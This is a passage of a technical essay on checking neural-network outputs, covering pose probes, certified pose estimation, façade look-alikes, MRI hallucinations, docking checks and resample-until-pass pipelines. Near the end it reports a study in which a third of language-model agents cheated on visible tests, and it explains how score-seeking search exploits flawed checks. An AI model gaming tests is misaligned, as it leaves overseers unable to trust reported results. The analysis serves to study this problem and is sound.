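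Keeping only the most confident half of VGGT's answers would therefore still leave about one bad pose in eight. The probe ranked failures much more accurately, even among high-confidence answers. Keeping the half of the pairs that the probe rated safest would give a failure rate of 3.8%.

The useful information appears partway through VGGT. The early layers process each image separately, and probes on them never scored above about 65%. Later layers combine the two images. Probe scores stayed near that level through the first ten of these layers, then rose from 69% to 93% over the next few. Srinivasan and Nordström suggest that the later layers retain evidence that the two views do not fit together, but that the part that outputs the poses discards it. During training, VGGT's confidence reduces the weight of pixels whose positions are hard to predict, so it does not measure whether the cameras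 are in the right places.

The researchers also used the probe to choose between VGGT and LoMa, a network that proposes matches between points, for each pair. This brought almost no benefit because LoMa was hardly ever worse than VGGT on these pairs. On an accuracy score out of 100, VGGT alone reached 19.9, LoMa alone reached 50.8, and the system that used the probe reached 51.1. Always choosing the better of the two would have reached only 52.1.

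### Why the probe gives no guarantee

A ROC-AUC of 93.5% describes how well the probe ranks pairs on average, not whether any particular pose is right. At a probability threshold of 50%, the probe caught 87.6% of the failures, and 78.9% of the pairs it flagged were real failures. It would therefore pass about 553 of the 903 pairs, and about 39 of those (7%) would be failures. A stricter threshold lowers that share, but no rule reduces it to zero. In one pair with an extreme difference in zoom, the median error was 115 pixels, but the probe put the risk of failure at only 17%.

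The probe was also trained on particular kinds of failure. Srinivasan and Nordström applied it unchanged to 1,500 pairs of indoor photographs, where 115 of VGGT's poses were off by more than 15 degrees. In 113 of these, the orientation was nearly right but the direction of movement between the cameras was wrong. Most came from cameras that were close together, where the images contain little information about that direction. The probe's ROC-AUC for these failures was 44.2%, slightly worse than guessing. A new probe trained on indoor photographs reached 91.0%, so VGGT's internal values did contain information about these failures. But training that probe required labelled examples of this type of failure, so engineers can't use this method for failures that nobody has noticed.

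The probe did carry over to landmark photographs. Its ROC-AUC for detecting orientation errors above 15 degrees was 97.5%, compared with 90.6% for VGGT's confidence, but only 22 of the 1,262 pairs had such errors.

The probe can become less useful when more photographs are compared with one another. The researchers built ten sets of 16 landmark photographs and used VGGT's answers for every pair to work out each camera's orientation. An ordinary least squares average was off by 1.27 degrees. A robust average, which limits the influence of answers inconsistent with the rest, was off by 0.70 degrees. Dropping the 10% of pairs with the highest risk scores from the probe reduced this to 0.66 degrees. Dropping every pair known to be wrong by more than 15 degrees gave 0.67 degrees, so even a perfect detector of these large errors would hardly have helped. Fewer than 2% of the pairs had errors that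 large, and the robust average had already limited their effect.

Networks can also learn to estimate their own error better. According to Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trust It or Not*, the confidence values of DUSt3R and MASt3R are learned weights that cannot be read as probabilities. Their method, Trust3R, trains an additional part of the network to predict a range of possible positions for each point. On one indoor test set, it lowered by 25% a measure of the error left after discarding the least certain points. This makes it more useful to rank points by certainty, but the ranges are still learned, so a narrow range does not prove that a point is in the right place.

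### Unrelated photographs

Collections of photographs from the internet often include some of a different place. Older pipelines usually reject these because too few of their matches fit the geometry. Han, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers*, measured how such photographs affect VGGT. Most of their tests mixed 30 photographs of one scene with 10, 30 or 50 from other scenes.

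Unrelated images made VGGT's poses for the good photographs worse. On a set of casually taken photographs, its position error rose from 0.079 with 10 unrelated images to 0.156 with 50, in the dataset's own units. On a set of landmarks, it rose from 0.307 to 0.383. VGGT's confidence values could not prevent this, because a program can use them only to delete doubtful points after the network has combined all the images.

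Like the probe, the remedy uses VGGT's internal values, but it needs no training. It compares each photograph's last-layer values with those of a reference photograph, removes every photograph whose similarity is below a fixed threshold, and runs VGGT again on the rest. On the landmark set, the error then stayed between 0.264 and 0.266 however many unrelated images the researchers had added.

The filter rejected between 58.6% and 98.5% of unrelated images, depending on the dataset. The researchers chose its threshold using two of the four test datasets, so these figures may be slightly too high. The filter improves reconstructions on average, but it cannot guarantee that the remaining photographs show the same scene.

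### Certificates for neural keypoints

A hard check can give a stronger result when the system has an exact model of the object's shape. Talak, Peng and Carlone (2022), in *Certifiable Object Pose Estimation*, built C-3PO, a system that finds the pose of an object such as a mug. It uses a computer model of the object's full shape and a *point cloud*, a set of 3D points that a depth sensor measures on the object's visible side.

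1. A neural network predicts the positions of certain keypoints on the object, including any on the hidden side.
2. A separate program adjusts the keypoints until the computer model fits the measured points as closely as possible, and calculates the pose.
3. The test of *observable correctness* passes if every measured point lies within a set distance of the model's surface.
4. The test of *nondegeneracy* passes if the measured points cover enough of the object to determine its pose. The researchers choose groups of keypoints that should be sufficient, and at least one whole group must lie close to measured points.

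Both tests are needed because a wrong pose can fit the data perfectly. If a mug's handle is out of sight, the model fits the visible side equally well with the handle at many angles. The observable correctness test accepts all these poses, and the nondegeneracy test rejects them because no measured point lies near the handle.

Let *S* be the set of poses that could have produced the measured points, which includes the true pose. If the system's output is also in *S*, and no two poses in *S* are more than a distance ζ apart, then the output is within ζ of the truth, so the two tests are enough. A program usually can't calculate *S* exactly, but the proof also works for any set that contains *S*.

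For C-3PO, ζ depends on the sensor noise and on the distance allowed in the test of observable correctness. If the noise is below 2 millimetres and the test allows 5, no point on the object's surface in the estimated pose is more than 7 millimetres from its true surface. This holds however the network produced the keypoints. C-3PO's tests compare the final answer with the sensor data, whereas a certificate of optimality covers only the calculation.

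The table gives the share of correct poses for three objects whose pose depends on a feature that is often hidden. A pose counts as correct if the average distance between the estimated and true surfaces is below 5% of the object's diameter, or below 2 centimetres for the cracker box.

| Object | Correct, all outputs | Correct, observable correctness passed | Correct, both tests passed | Outputs that passed both |
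|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 78% | 78% | 100% | 32% |
| Mug | 68% | 83% | 100% | 22% |
| Cracker box | 68% | 69% | 100% | 42% |

The accepted outputs also had smaller errors. Accuracy scores, out of 100, rose from 64 to 80 for the cap, from 54 to 70 for the mug and from 54 to 81 for the cracker box. The test of observable correctness did little by itself for the cap and the cracker box. All of the cap's outputs passed it, including the 22% that were wrong.

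However, the system often abstained. The percentages fit a test set of 50 scans per object, which would mean that it accepted 48 of 150 outputs and rejected 59 of the 107 correct ones. Some of those rejections were probably justified, since an output can be right by luck when the scan does not determine the pose. Even 48 correct answers out of 48 would be too few to show that errors are rare, because a system that was wrong 6% of the time would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

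The case for trusting C-3PO therefore depends mainly on the proof, which holds only if the sensor noise stays below a known limit, the computer model has the right shape, and the chosen groups of keypoints determine the pose. Talak and colleagues found the last condition hard to prove and chose the groups by hand. The trusted base includes these groups, the sensor and the computer model, but not the network.

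C-3PO also rejected scans of the wrong objects. The researchers trained a separate version for each of five objects, including a table, a chair and a bottle, and gave each version scans of the other four. None of the outputs passed the test of observable correctness.

### Cross-checks between modules

A self-driving car has no computer model of everything it might meet, but several of its modules observe the same road. One may detect obstacles with a camera, another with LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser, and a third may combine their results. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) study how to use disagreements between modules to identify the faulty ones.

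When the camera reports an obstacle and the LiDAR does not, at least one of them is wrong, assuming the comparison itself is reliable. Identifying which one requires more modules and more comparisons. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) uses a measure for this from research that began in the late 1960s on multiprocessor computers. A system is *t-diagnosable* if the test results always identify every faulty module, as long as no more than *t* are faulty.

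Suppose five modules estimate the same distance and a program compares every pair. Three report 20 metres and two report 35. If at most two modules can be faulty, the three that agree must be right. If three can be faulty, the same reports could come from three faulty modules that agree and two good ones. Five modules are therefore at most 2-diagnosable, and in general the number of faulty modules, *t*, must be less than half the total. The same limit applies to false measurements in robust estimation, for the same reason.

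Missing comparisons can lower the limit further. Suppose five modules are in a row, each is compared only with its neighbours, and at most two are faulty. If only the comparison between the second and third fails, the first two modules must be faulty and agree with each other, because the only other explanation is that the last three are faulty. If the comparisons on both sides of the second module fail and the other two pass, the second module must be faulty. But the results don't show whether the first is faulty too, because a comparison between two faulty modules can also fail.

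One method that Antonante and colleagues propose looks for the smallest set of faults that could explain the test results. In the example with five distances, it would identify the two modules that reported 35 metres as faulty, which is wrong if the other three share a fault. Others estimate probabilities or learn from past failures. The team tested the methods in a driving simulator with Baidu's Apollo software, where some identified faults more accurately than common alternatives. The monitors usually took less than 5 milliseconds and, in realistic scenarios, gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident.

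These results depend on how often modules fail in the same way. In one of the probability models, each active fault has its own independent chance of making a comparison fail. If that chance is 90% for the camera and 90% for the LiDAR, the comparison should pass only 1% of the time when both are faulty. But if both modules miss the same pedestrian, their outputs agree and the comparison may pass every time. Antonante and colleagues therefore allow for tests that can pass when all the modules they compare are faulty. They give the example of two image classifiers trained on similar data. If both assign the same wrong label to an object, comparing their outputs cannot reveal the mistake.

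## Which false outputs pass when the invariants are incomplete?

A false output can pass a check because two classifiers trained on similar data share a mistake. It can also pass when the sensor works perfectly, the verifier has no bugs, and nobody is trying to deceive it. If the true state of the world and a false one would produce the same data, a check that reads only those data cannot tell them apart. This happens with photographs of symmetrical buildings, images that a network reconstructs from too few measurements, and predictions of how a drug binds to a protein.

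### Buildings with matching sides

Big Ben's clock tower in London has four nearly identical faces. If one photograph shows the north face and another the east, matching software pairs the details of one clock with those of the other. Because the two faces have the same shape, the pairs fit a single rigid scene, and the program finds a geometry that satisfies the epipolar constraint but puts the second camera on the wrong side of the tower. In a 3D model built from many such photographs, the four sides merge.

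Cai, Tung and colleagues (2023), in *Doppelgangers*, collected pairs like this to test whether software can learn to recognise them. Wikimedia Commons, a public library of images, sorts photographs of many landmarks by direction, for example into the north and south façades of a church, so the researchers could work out whether two photographs showed the same side. They kept only pairs in which COLMAP had found matches, which left more than 1 million similar-looking pairs from 222 landmarks. They labelled 178,000 of these false.

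Fifteen agreeing matches, the minimum COLMAP requires by default, are strong evidence if false matches land at random. But matches between two similar façades all come from the same resemblance, so they are not independent evidence, and a façade with more ornament produces more of them. To test how well match counts separate true pairs from false ones, Cai and colleagues took 4,660 pairs from 16 landmarks, half of them false, and used RANSAC to discard the matches that did not fit. They then ranked the pairs by the number of matches left, or by that number as a share of all keypoints. SIFT is a hand-designed method for finding and describing keypoints, and LoFTR is a neural network that proposes matches.

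| Ranking pairs by | Average precision | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Number of SIFT matches | 83.4% | 80.2% |
| Share of SIFT keypoints matched | 81.2% | 77.1% |
| Number of LoFTR matches | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Share of LoFTR keypoints matched | 86.0% | 80.3% |
| Cai and colleagues' classifier | 95.2% | 93.8% |

Whichever count was used, a false pair outscored a true one about one time in five. The neural matcher did hardly better than the hand-written one, which is unsurprising, since the details it paired do look alike. Raising the minimum number of matches helped only a little. On 16 collections of photographs chosen for their repeated structures, COLMAP built no correct 3D models with its default minimum of 15 matches and five with a minimum of 150.

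The places where matches are missing are more informative than the number of matches. The front and back of the Arc de Triomphe in Paris match well across the top, but the sculptures lower down are different, so the keypoints on them have no matches. Matches across the top are about equally likely whether the photographs show one side or two, so by Bayes' rule even a thousand of them leave the odds almost unchanged. If the sculptures fail to match in 5% of pairs from the same side, because of shadows or crowds, and in 90% of pairs from opposite sides, then a failure makes the odds that the sides differ 18 times higher.

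Cai and colleagues' classifier is a network that takes both photographs, roughly aligned, and maps of the keypoints and of the matches that survived RANSAC. In a version trained on less data, removing the maps lowered average precision from 93.6% to 64.7%. When the classifier filtered pairs before COLMAP used them, COLMAP produced correct models for 12 of the 16 collections. The best of four earlier methods, which relied on hand-written rules about the whole collection, gave correct models for 10.

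A hard rule would be preferable, but no obvious one exists. A verifier that required every keypoint on a shared surface to find a match would reject many true pairs, because scaffolding and parked vans also prevent matches. Cai and colleagues instead used a network to weigh the missing matches, so the system again depends on a learned component that nothing verifies.

That arrangement proved weak on a different kind of photograph. In *Doppelgangers++*, Xiangli, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested the original classifier on street scenes from Mapillary, a public collection of geotagged photographs. Its average precision was 95.4% on landmarks but 56.6% on the streets, where guessing would give about 50%. Their own classifier reads the internal values of MASt3R, much as the probe described earlier reads VGGT's. It scored 95.0% on the streets after training on the same landmarks, and 96.8% after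 they added photographs of everyday places. MASt3R's own 3D output often merges look-alike surfaces, even though its internal values contain enough information to separate them.

Average precision makes a filter of this kind look better than it is, because a few surviving false pairs can spoil a whole 3D model. Xiangli and colleagues therefore also calculated what share of the true pairs the classifier could keep if at most 1% of the accepted pairs were false. It could keep 73.6% on the streets and 64.2% on the landmarks. That may be good enough for building models, but it doesn't guarantee that any given accepted pair is true.

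### A check that does not look at the façade

Xiangli and colleagues also used a source of evidence that has nothing to do with how a building looks, which is the satellite positioning system GPS. In preparing training data, they treated two photographs with many consistent matches as a false pair if the cameras had been far apart. They also used GPS to check finished 3D models:

1. They collected geotagged photographs taken around the building.
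2. COLMAP placed each photograph in the finished model, using only what it showed.
3. RANSAC looked for one combination of shift, rotation and scale that would line up these camera positions with their GPS coordinates.
4. The share of photographs that lined up became the model's score.

If a model wrongly merges two sides of a building, photographs taken on opposite sides appear close together in the model but far apart on the map. For the Belvedere palace in Vienna, 52.1% of the photographs' map positions lined up with COLMAP's unfiltered model, compared with 45.1% after filtering with the older classifier and 87.4% with the new one. Across 21 scenes, the share that lined up after filtering with the new classifier ranged from 83.1% to 100%.

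This check can still fail. Horizontal coordinates would not separate two identical offices on different floors. Geotags are also often inaccurate, so a correct model can get a poor score, and Xiangli and colleagues use the scores only to compare methods on the same scene. They also kept GPS out of the reconstruction itself because many collections have no geotags or very poor ones.

Pritts, Sauer and colleagues (2026) found in *BlobBoards* that geometric agreement alone did not reliably identify printed boards designed to be told apart. The boards serve as position markers for robots and cameras, and each is covered with hundreds of dark spots in a random pattern. Software compares the spots in an image with a gallery of known boards and uses RANSAC to find each board's pose. But other objects, such as trees, can produce so many spot-like detections that some fit a board that isn't there.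 Requiring more spots to agree would exclude these phantom boards but would also reject real ones with few usable spots.

The team kept the minimum low and added an appearance test. A network describes the area around each spot, and at least half of the agreeing spots must score 0.6 or more for similarity to the printed pattern. Median scores were between 0.07 and 0.37 for phantom boards and between 0.73 and 0.97 for real ones. The gap is wide, but the score comes from a network, as it does in the doppelganger classifiers.

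In the main experiment, the system reported 1,346 poses and never confused one board with another. The evidence for this again came from outside the image, from a motion-capture system that tracked the rigid panel holding the boards. The boards were at least 47.8 millimetres apart, so a mix-up would have produced an error about ten times larger than the typical 4.5 millimetres. The experiment was easier than ordinary use in one respect, because all 30 boards in the gallery were always present and the software could not report an absent one by mistake.

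A correctly identified board can still be given the wrong orientation. From a distance, a flat board tilted slightly towards the camera looks almost the same as one tilted away from it, so both poses fit the spots and pass the appearance test. Pritts and colleagues added a comparison of how closely each pose fits, which reduced the number of poses more than 10 degrees off from 45 to 33.

### Two pixels and one measurement

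In image reconstruction, the invariant is a simple equation, so we can see exactly which false outputs a check would pass. If *x* is the unknown image as a list of pixel values, *y* is the scanner's measurements, and the matrix *A* represents the effect of the scanner, then *y* = *Ax* when there is no noise. A reconstruction is *consistent* if multiplying it by *A* gives back the measurements.

Suppose the image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 10. The images (7, 3) and (5, 5) are both consistent with that measurement. They differ by (2, −2), which sums to zero, so the scanner cannot detect the difference. The set of all images that *A* turns into zero is its *null space*, or *kernel*, and here it consists of the multiples of (1, −1). Adding anything from the null space to an image leaves *y* unchanged. Measuring the sum more precisely would not help to distinguish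 the two images.

Other conditions can shorten the list of candidates. The table adds them one at a time.

| Condition added | Images still possible |
|---|---|
| Pixel values are whole numbers, none below 0 | 11 |
| The left pixel is at least as bright as the right | 6 |
| A second scan of the sum also gives 10 | 6 |
| A scan of the left pixel alone gives 5 | 1 |

A second scan of the sum of the two pixels adds nothing because it has the same null space as the first. Scanning the left pixel alone works because it responds to (1, −1), a change that leaves the sum the same.

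*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) splits a reconstructed image *x* into two parts. The measurements determine the first part, *A*⁺*Ax*, where *A* maps an image to its measurements and the pseudoinverse *A*⁺ maps measurements back to an image without adding anything from the null space. The remainder, *x* − *A*⁺*Ax*, lies in the null space. If the only measurement is that two values sum to 10, and the reconstruction is (7, 3), the first part is (5, 5) and the remainder is (2, −2). The measurements don't determine the remainder, so it must come from the method's assumptions about what images look like, which a neural network learns in training.

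A hallucination map shows, pixel by pixel, where a reconstruction contains false structure of this kind. In the reconstruction (7, 3), the (2, −2) component is false if the true image was (5, 5) but correct if the true image was (7, 3). Mapping errors in the null space therefore requires the true image, which researchers have in simulations but doctors do not.

Noise lets more false outputs pass. Suppose a second scanner measures 1.01 times the left pixel plus the right one. Its null space is different from the first scanner's, so in principle the two measurements together determine both pixels. But (7, 3) gives 10.07 and (5, 5) gives 10.05, so if the reading can be off by 0.05 in either direction, a reading of 10.06 fits both. Bhadra and colleagues allow for this by including components that the scanner measures only weakly in a *generalised* null space.

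### Accuracy on one image can cause a fabrication in another

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) prove in *The troublesome kernel* that training a better network can make matters worse. One of their theorems covers methods that do too well on a single image. In the two-pixel scanner, a network that reconstructs (7, 3) perfectly must return (7, 3) for a measurement of 10. The image (5, 5) also gives a measurement of 10, so the network returns (7, 3) for it too, adding the detail (2, −2), which isn't there. The theorem extends this to details that change the measurements by less than the noise.

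To reconstruct both (7, 3) and (5, 5) correctly from the second scanner's reading, a network would have to output (7, 3) at 10.07 and (5, 5) at 10.05. A change of 0.02 in the reading would then shift the output by about 2.8, 141 times as much, and noise alone could switch it from one image to the other. Gottschling and colleagues prove more generally that methods that overperform on two or more images can hallucinate or be unstable. According to the abstract of the *SIAM Review* version, such failures "are not rare events, and may be encouraged by standard training".

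Those theorems are about accuracy. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, ask what happens when every reconstruction has to pass two checks: it must be consistent with the measurements to within the noise, and it must be realistic, meaning that it belongs to a given set of possible images. For one measurement *y*, call the images that pass both checks the *feasible set*, and let *D* be the largest distance between any two of them. Iagaru and colleagues prove a limit in each direction:

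- As with C-3PO's poses, a reconstruction that passes both checks is within *D* of the true image, which rules out larger false details.
- If *D* is above zero and a method's answers for *y* are all close together, then for some true image in the feasible set the method adds or removes a false detail. Half of *D* is also the lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve.

The second limit does not depend on how the method works, so it applies equally to a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and to a hand-written algorithm.

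Requiring realistic images can make the error larger here. Suppose the only realistic images with a sum of 10 are (7, 3) and (3, 7), because every picture has a bright side and a dark side. They are about 5.7 apart. Their average, (5, 5), would be off by only 2.8 in either case, but it fails the realism check. A method that passes must pick one of the two, and it is off by 5.7 whenever it picks wrongly. The wrong pick also looks like a finished picture, so it gives no sign of the uncertainty that a blurred image would show.

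### What happens in real images

Iagaru and colleagues tested this first on handwritten digits. They shrank images from 28 × 28 pixels to 12 × 12, trained networks to restore them at three levels of noise, and left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. Without noise, no two images in the collection had exactly the same small version, so *D* was zero. The network made no visible hallucinations in 100 test images and restored the digits it had never seen. With noise, the closest small images became indistinguishable and the hallucinations began. One 4 was restored as a 9. All the outputs of the networks trained with noise passed the consistency check.

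For larger images, the team devised a test that needs no true image. They take a detail, such as a cyst, from another image, remove everything in it that the scanner would register, and paste the remainder into the reconstruction. If the result still looks like a real image with a cyst, the measurements cannot show whether the cyst is there. If removing the measurable part has ruined the detail, the scanner would have picked it up, so a reconstruction consistent with the measurements can be trusted about that detail.

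They applied the test to brain scans by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), where taking only part of the data shortens the scan. In scans sped up eightfold, they could add a pineal cyst, add or remove blood vessels, and replace a ventricle, one of the brain's fluid-filled spaces, while barely changing the measurements. The network they tested produced nearly the same images from the altered scans as from the originals, so the cyst disappeared. They could not hide a larger mass intact in the same way, because much of it affected the measurements.

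However, the team searched more than 16,500 real brain images for two that the scanner could not tell apart and found none. They made every confusable pair in the MRI tests themselves and judged by eye whether it looked realistic. The theorems' conclusions hold if both images are possible, but whether they are remains a medical question.

Clinical experience suggests the concern is justified. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning program that speeds up MRI. Image quality matched or exceeded that of the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. Two patients' images had spots in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. Other scans from the same examinations, some at high resolution, confirmed that there were no lesions. However, the study counted all kinds of artefacts, and a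 consistency check might have caught some of them.

The satellite tests used a diffusion model that sharpens images from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5, turning each original pixel into 16. In one scene, the researchers could replace buildings in good condition with dilapidated ones with almost no change to the coarse image, so no method could determine the buildings' condition from that image alone. When they tried to remove a group of houses, the houses only blurred, which means the coarse image contained good evidence that houses stood there. A reconstruction can therefore be reliable about whether a house exists but not about its condition.

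A diffusion model can partly get around the theorem by producing many reconstructions from one measurement. If the samples include both good and dilapidated buildings, a user can see that the measurement doesn't settle the building's condition. But the samples depend on what the model learned in training. If the training data included few dilapidated buildings, all the samples may show good ones, and their agreement will make the result look certain.

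### Molecules that obey the rules in the wrong place

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on the surface of a protein. Programs that predict the fit output a *pose*, the position of every atom of the drug inside the pocket. In 2023 Martin Buttenschoen, Garrett Morris and Charlotte Deane released PoseBusters, a set of hard checks on these predictions. It checks, for example, that bonds have normal lengths, that rings that should be flat are flat, and that the drug's atoms don't overlap the protein's. They tested five deep-learning programs and two conventional ones. The deep-learning programs often produced molecules that could not exist, even when they put the drug in roughly the right place, and none of them outperformed the conventional programs when predictions also had to be physically plausible.

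These checks can rule out a pose with overlapping atoms, which is certainly wrong, but a pose that passes may still be wrong. For example, turning a long, fairly symmetrical drug end to end in a roomy, slot-shaped pocket leaves its bonds and rings unchanged and causes no collisions. Both poses are physically valid, but only one puts the drug's chemical groups next to the parts of the protein that hold them. Researchers usually count a pose as correct if its atoms are within 2 ångströms of their true positions on average (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). They need an experimentally determined structure to measure that, and for a new drug there isn't one yet.

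Newer networks predict the structure of the protein and the drug together. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether four of these networks, including AlphaFold 3, respond to the chemistry of the binding pocket. Their main example was the protein CDK2 with ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. The networks still placed ATP in the pocket in much the same way. They also tended to place it there when the researchers instead filled the pocket with a bulky amino acid.

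A check for overlapping atoms can catch some of the errors in the crowded pocket. It does not help with the glycine version, where the pocket has more room and ATP has less to collide with. The team exposed the problem by comparing two predictions. They changed the input in a way that should have changed the output, and the output stayed the same. This is useful evidence that the networks had partly memorised where ATP goes, but it is not evidence about any single pose. The team also relied on chemical reasoning, without a laboratory test, to conclude that ATP should no longer bind as before. An experimental structure of the altered protein, or a measurement of how strongly ATP binds to it, would show whether that is true.

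### Would more invariants be enough?

An engineer might reply that all these checks were unfinished, and that someone can add a rule for each failure, as programmers do when they find a bug, until no false output gets through.

For some problems this is right. The sorting check needed only one more rule to become sound, because the input determines the correct output. A strong enough rule about the world can have the same effect. If the two pixels show a single evenly lit wall, they must be equal, so a sum of 10 leaves only (5, 5). The noiseless digits were an example of this, because no two images in the collection shared the same data.

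Adding rules to a verifier doesn't help when two possible states of the world, *a* and *b*, give the same data but require different outputs. Every rule reads the same data, so the verifier must treat a given output the same way in both states. If it accepts the correct output for *a*, it is not sound, because it also accepts that output when *b* is true, and if it rejects that output, it is not complete, because it rejects a correct output when *a* is true.

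A verifier can still protect its users by abstaining in both cases, as C-3PO did when a mug's handle was out of sight. The alternative is to add a rule that declares *b* impossible. If *b* is merely rare, that rule enforces a statistic as an invariant and rejects correct outputs when *b* occurs. For example, a rule that brains have normal anatomy would remove most false cysts from MRI reconstructions, but it would also remove real ones, which may be the reason for the scan.

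If abstaining is unacceptable and *b* really can happen, the system needs another measurement that would give different results in *a* and *b*. GPS could distinguish the sides of a palace, but a second photograph of the same façade could not. A longer scan could provide the extra measurement for a suspected cyst. The new instrument then becomes part of the trusted base, with its own errors and blind spots.

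Someone also has to know which measurement to add. For a scanner with a known matrix *A*, a program can calculate the null space in advance, which shows what the consistency check will miss. Nobody can do this for building façades or protein pockets, so engineers learn which false states pass those checks mostly by encountering them, as they did when 3D reconstruction merged the sides of Big Ben.

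## What happens when a system keeps trying until it passes?

Photographs of look-alike façades can pass a geometric check by accident. A system that retries after every rejection makes such accidents more likely, because it stops only when something passes. Retrying does no harm if the check is sound, because no wrong answer can pass. Otherwise, the harm depends largely on how often the network's answers are right before checking.

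### The share of accepted answers that are wrong

Let *p* be the share of the network's proposals that are correct, *c* the chance that a correct proposal passes the check, and *f* the chance that a wrong one passes. For a fixed rule such as the last-digit check, *f* is the share of the network's wrong proposals that happen to satisfy the rule. Out of many proposals, a share *pc* are correct and pass, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and pass. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is therefore

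(1 − *p*)*f* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose the check accepts every correct proposal and one wrong proposal in ten, so that *c* = 1 and *f* = 0.1.

| Share of proposals that are correct (*p*) | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 91% |

The check is the same in every row. Engineers who test it on easy questions will find it reliable, but it will then fail on the hard questions they wanted it for.

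More tries don't change these percentages as long as the proposals are independent. Each try passes with probability *a* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*, so *K* tries produce an answer with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)ᴷ. But an answer accepted on the fiftieth try is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first. For *p* = 0.01, the possible results are:

| Tries allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
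|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.9% | 89.1% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 62.2% | 31.5% |
| 50 | 9.1% | 90.5% | 0.3% |

With one try, the system usually abstains, as it should when the network is right 1% of the time. With fifty tries, it answers in nearly all of those cases, and about ten answers are wrong for each one that is right. If the network cannot solve a problem at all, *p* is zero and every accepted answer is wrong, however small *f* is.

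A very small *f* still helps, because the chance that *K* wrong proposals produce a false acceptance is at most *Kf*. If *f* is one in a million, a thousand tries per question is acceptable, but a billion is not.

### Resampling programs until the tests pass

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short programs written by language models of the time. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of small programming tasks with a few tests each, and extended versions of both with many more tests. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. They ran the programs that passed the original tests on the extended tests, and counted a program as correct if it passed everything. The extended tests can miss errors too, so the real error rates are at least as high as the measured ones.

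Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the extended tests more often, as the formula predicts when *p* is lower. Even with unlimited resampling, a model's accuracy cannot exceed the share of its passing programs that are correct. For many of the weaker models, that limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single try.

The share of false acceptances also rose with the number of tries. The formula predicts that this share stays constant over independent tries at a single problem, but a benchmark mixes easy problems with hard ones, so its overall share can rise. Suppose a system faces 100 questions, and the network is right nine times in ten on 80 of them but can never solve the other 20. With *c* = 1 and *f* = 0.1, one try per question gives 72 right answers and about 3 wrong ones, so 4% of the accepted answers are wrong. After 50 tries, the system has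 accepted an answer to nearly every question, including the 20 it cannot solve, and 21% of the accepted answers are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues then scored a right answer as 1, no answer as 0, and a wrong answer as a penalty that they varied from 0 to 8 points. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they didn't count computing time against extra tries. With a high enough penalty, the best policy was not to try at all. For a penalty of *r*, releasing an answer raises the expected score only if its chance of being wrong is below 1/(1 + *r*), which is 20% for a penalty of 4. In the example with 100 questions, about 22% of the answers accepted on the second try are wrong, so with that penalty the system should stop after the first.

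The rise was steep for some models and gradual for others, and the researchers could not explain the difference. All the models are long out of date, and a current model would have a much higher *p* on these tasks. But people now give models harder tasks, and the formula applies to those too.

### Why passing tests does not make a program correct

In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf and colleagues illustrate unit testing with three tests of a sorting program. The program must leave 1, 2, 3 unchanged, return an empty list for an empty list, and turn 3, 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 2, 3. A program could pass all three tests by reversing the list if the first number is larger than the last and otherwise doing nothing. But it would turn 2, 3, 1 into 1, 3, 2 instead of 1, 2, 3.

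Real failures are often just as mundane. Stroebl and colleagues read ten programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. One was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they could not reveal the error. Others mishandled an empty list or were too slow on large inputs.

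More tests reduce *f* but don't bring it to zero. If a program is wrong on a fraction *e* of its inputs, it passes *n* randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A thousand tests will almost certainly expose a program that fails on 1% of inputs, but a program that fails on one input in a million will pass them all 99.9% of the time.

Wilf and colleagues avoid the problem by using Verus, the sound verifier for Rust programs, to train a small language model. One copy of the model writes specifications, another tries to write programs that meet them, and the researchers train only on the programs that Verus accepts. When they trained on every program instead, single-try success fell from 65.6% to 31.8% on one set of problems and by about half on two others. The experiment compares a sound check with no check, so it doesn't show how much worse unit tests would have been.

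Newer models also produce work aimed at the tests themselves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents (language models that carry out a task over many steps) built on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. This figure doesn't include ordinary mistakes that slip past the tests.

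### When the search learns what passes

Blind resampling gives the network no feedback from rejections, so *f* stays the same. Many systems instead train the network on outputs that passed, or have it write variations on them, which raises *f*.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, with *p* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.1. Ten are right and pass, and 99 are wrong and pass. If the next round consists of close copies of those 109, each of which passes as its original did, the share of correct proposals rises from 1% to 9%. But all the wrong proposals in the new round also pass, so *f* is now 100% and the check no longer separates right from wrong.

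Ranking outputs by a score can make matters worse. The problem limits how high a correct solution can score, but a false solution can exceed that limit by exploiting a large enough flaw in the scoring program. A search for the highest score will then select the false solution, even when good solutions are available.

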